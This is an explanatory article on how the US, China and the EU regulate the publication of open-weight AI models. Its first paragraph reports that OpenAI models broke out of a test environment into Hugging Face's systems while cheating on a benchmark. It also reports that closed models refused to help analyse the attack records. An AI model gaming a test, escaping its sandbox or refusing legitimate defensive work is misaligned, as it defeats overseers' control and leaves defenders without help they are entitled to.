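Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members include SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Its announcement says the world needs both closed and open models. The alliance also argues that defenders must be able to run advanced AI on their own computers, and an incident that month supports this. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face then tried to analyse records of the attack, but closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models that anyone could already download.

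### The American debate over Chinese models

The signatories were responding to reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). American companies need a licence to supply technology to firms on this list. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

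Kimi K3 revived the debate in July. Officials considered a ban and milder measures, such as cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese companies that had stolen intellectual property through distillation.

In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US government had not banned these models or put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. By November, officials were discussing a much weaker measure, which would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Reuters story *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, published in The Jerusalem Post, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service.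 Reuters couldn't tell whether the idea was gaining support.

A disclosure rule would only add costs, mostly for users. Even a ban on using Chinese models in America wouldn't prohibit Moonshot from publishing them in China. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reported that downloadable weights could make such a ban nearly impossible to enforce. A company can retrain a model, rename it and run it on its own computers, where outsiders can't easily tell what it is.

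Sanctions on a developer would have a greater effect. Hugging Face is an American company and might have to remove a sanctioned developer's models, although the developer could publish them on a Chinese site instead. American hosts would probably have to stop paying Moonshot, which would lose part of the income that helps it afford to publish. Sanctions wouldn't necessarily target openness, however. Truth on the Market notes that the government complained about chip smuggling and fraudulent access to American models, which a developer of closed models could also engage in.

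### What American developers face

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law adds some paperwork to publishing weights but doesn't forbid it.

The federal government has so far relied on informal pressure. In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest frontier models, and that it had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints the story, also quotes a White House official denying that the government approves releases. A developer can comply with such a request by letting in a few customers at a time. It can't limit access to weights that anyone can download, so in practice it would have to delay publishing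 them.

Several proposals in Congress would turn this pressure into law. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme. The text on congress.wiki defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Legisletter's *S. 2938* concludes that publishing a covered model would trigger the bill's rules. The rules would delay publication, but no more than they would delay a closed launch.

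According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were negotiating a draft bill in September that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, override state laws such as California's, and let the government block unsafe models. The government could therefore forbid particular releases, but with open weights it would have to act before publication.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

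Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, doesn't mention weights, but its definition of superintelligence would be especially restrictive for open-weight models. The definition includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities across a broad range of tasks. The developer of a closed model could argue that outsiders have no way to modify it, but a developer who publishes the weights can't, because anyone can retrain the model.

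The bill would also ban possessing, developing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One of these traits is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. If a published model turned out to have that ability, every university, company and hobbyist with a copy would be breaking the law. The new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, but it could hardly find every copy of a widely downloaded model, especially abroad.

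People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a developer that published weights without checking what the model could do after retraining would be taking a serious risk.

The bill would forbid publishing any leading model, and it might forbid even possessing one. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors say today's models can already automate research. If that is right, Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't legally keep their current models even on their own computers.

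Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, whose term ends in January 2027. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. Its effect on the release of weights would depend on whether it covers possessing a model that could do such work or only doing the work.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

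The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It covers any company that makes such a model available in the EU, including one in California or Beijing that publishes weights for Europeans to download.

The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation requirements. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The developer then doesn't have to write detailed technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, since they can examine the model themselves. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because people can't work out from the weights what data the model was trained on.

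A licence with a revenue limit probably doesn't qualify. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain scale or require a separate commercial agreement, as Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open and Moonshot's for Kimi K3 do.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", as Constantin pointed out when Meta was deciding whether to publish Muse Spark 1.3. Openness makes a model easier to study, which is a good reason to ask for less documentation. But it doesn't make a dangerous ability less dangerous, and the developer can't withdraw the model later. According to the Act's preamble, developers may find it harder to comply once an open model is released.

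The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit in China's draft export controls. Kimi K3.1 Pro would exceed the Act's limit after training on about 16 trillion tokens, compared with 160 trillion for China's, and Moonshot very probably used more than 16 trillion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses at most 16 billion parameters at a time and would need about 104 trillion tokens to exceed the Act's limit, so it may be below it.

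The Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities, so training a frontier model with less compute wouldn't be enough to qualify it for the exemption. The Act counts capabilities as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and an open-weight model that matched the public frontier would meet that description.

| Duty under the AI Act | Ordinary open-source model | Published model with systemic risk |
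|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | No | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Tests for systemic risks, and steps to reduce them | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model | No | Yes |

Developers of closed frontier models have the same duties, but some of these duties work differently for published weights. A company with a closed model can watch for serious incidents in its own records, while the publisher of an open one has to rely on reports from other people. Protecting the weights from theft becomes pointless once anyone can download them, and the security measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice stop applying at that point. Reducing the risks is the hardest duty to meet, since the developer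 has to do it before publication with safeguards that users can't easily remove.

The Act therefore adds cost and probably some delay, but doesn't forbid publication in general. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed the computing limit or will pass it. This deadline can fall months before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

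The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could prevent a release, but it would do little after one. A developer that didn't want to deal with the rules could try to leave Europe out. Meta did this in 2025 with Llama 4, withholding the licence from people and companies based in the EU.
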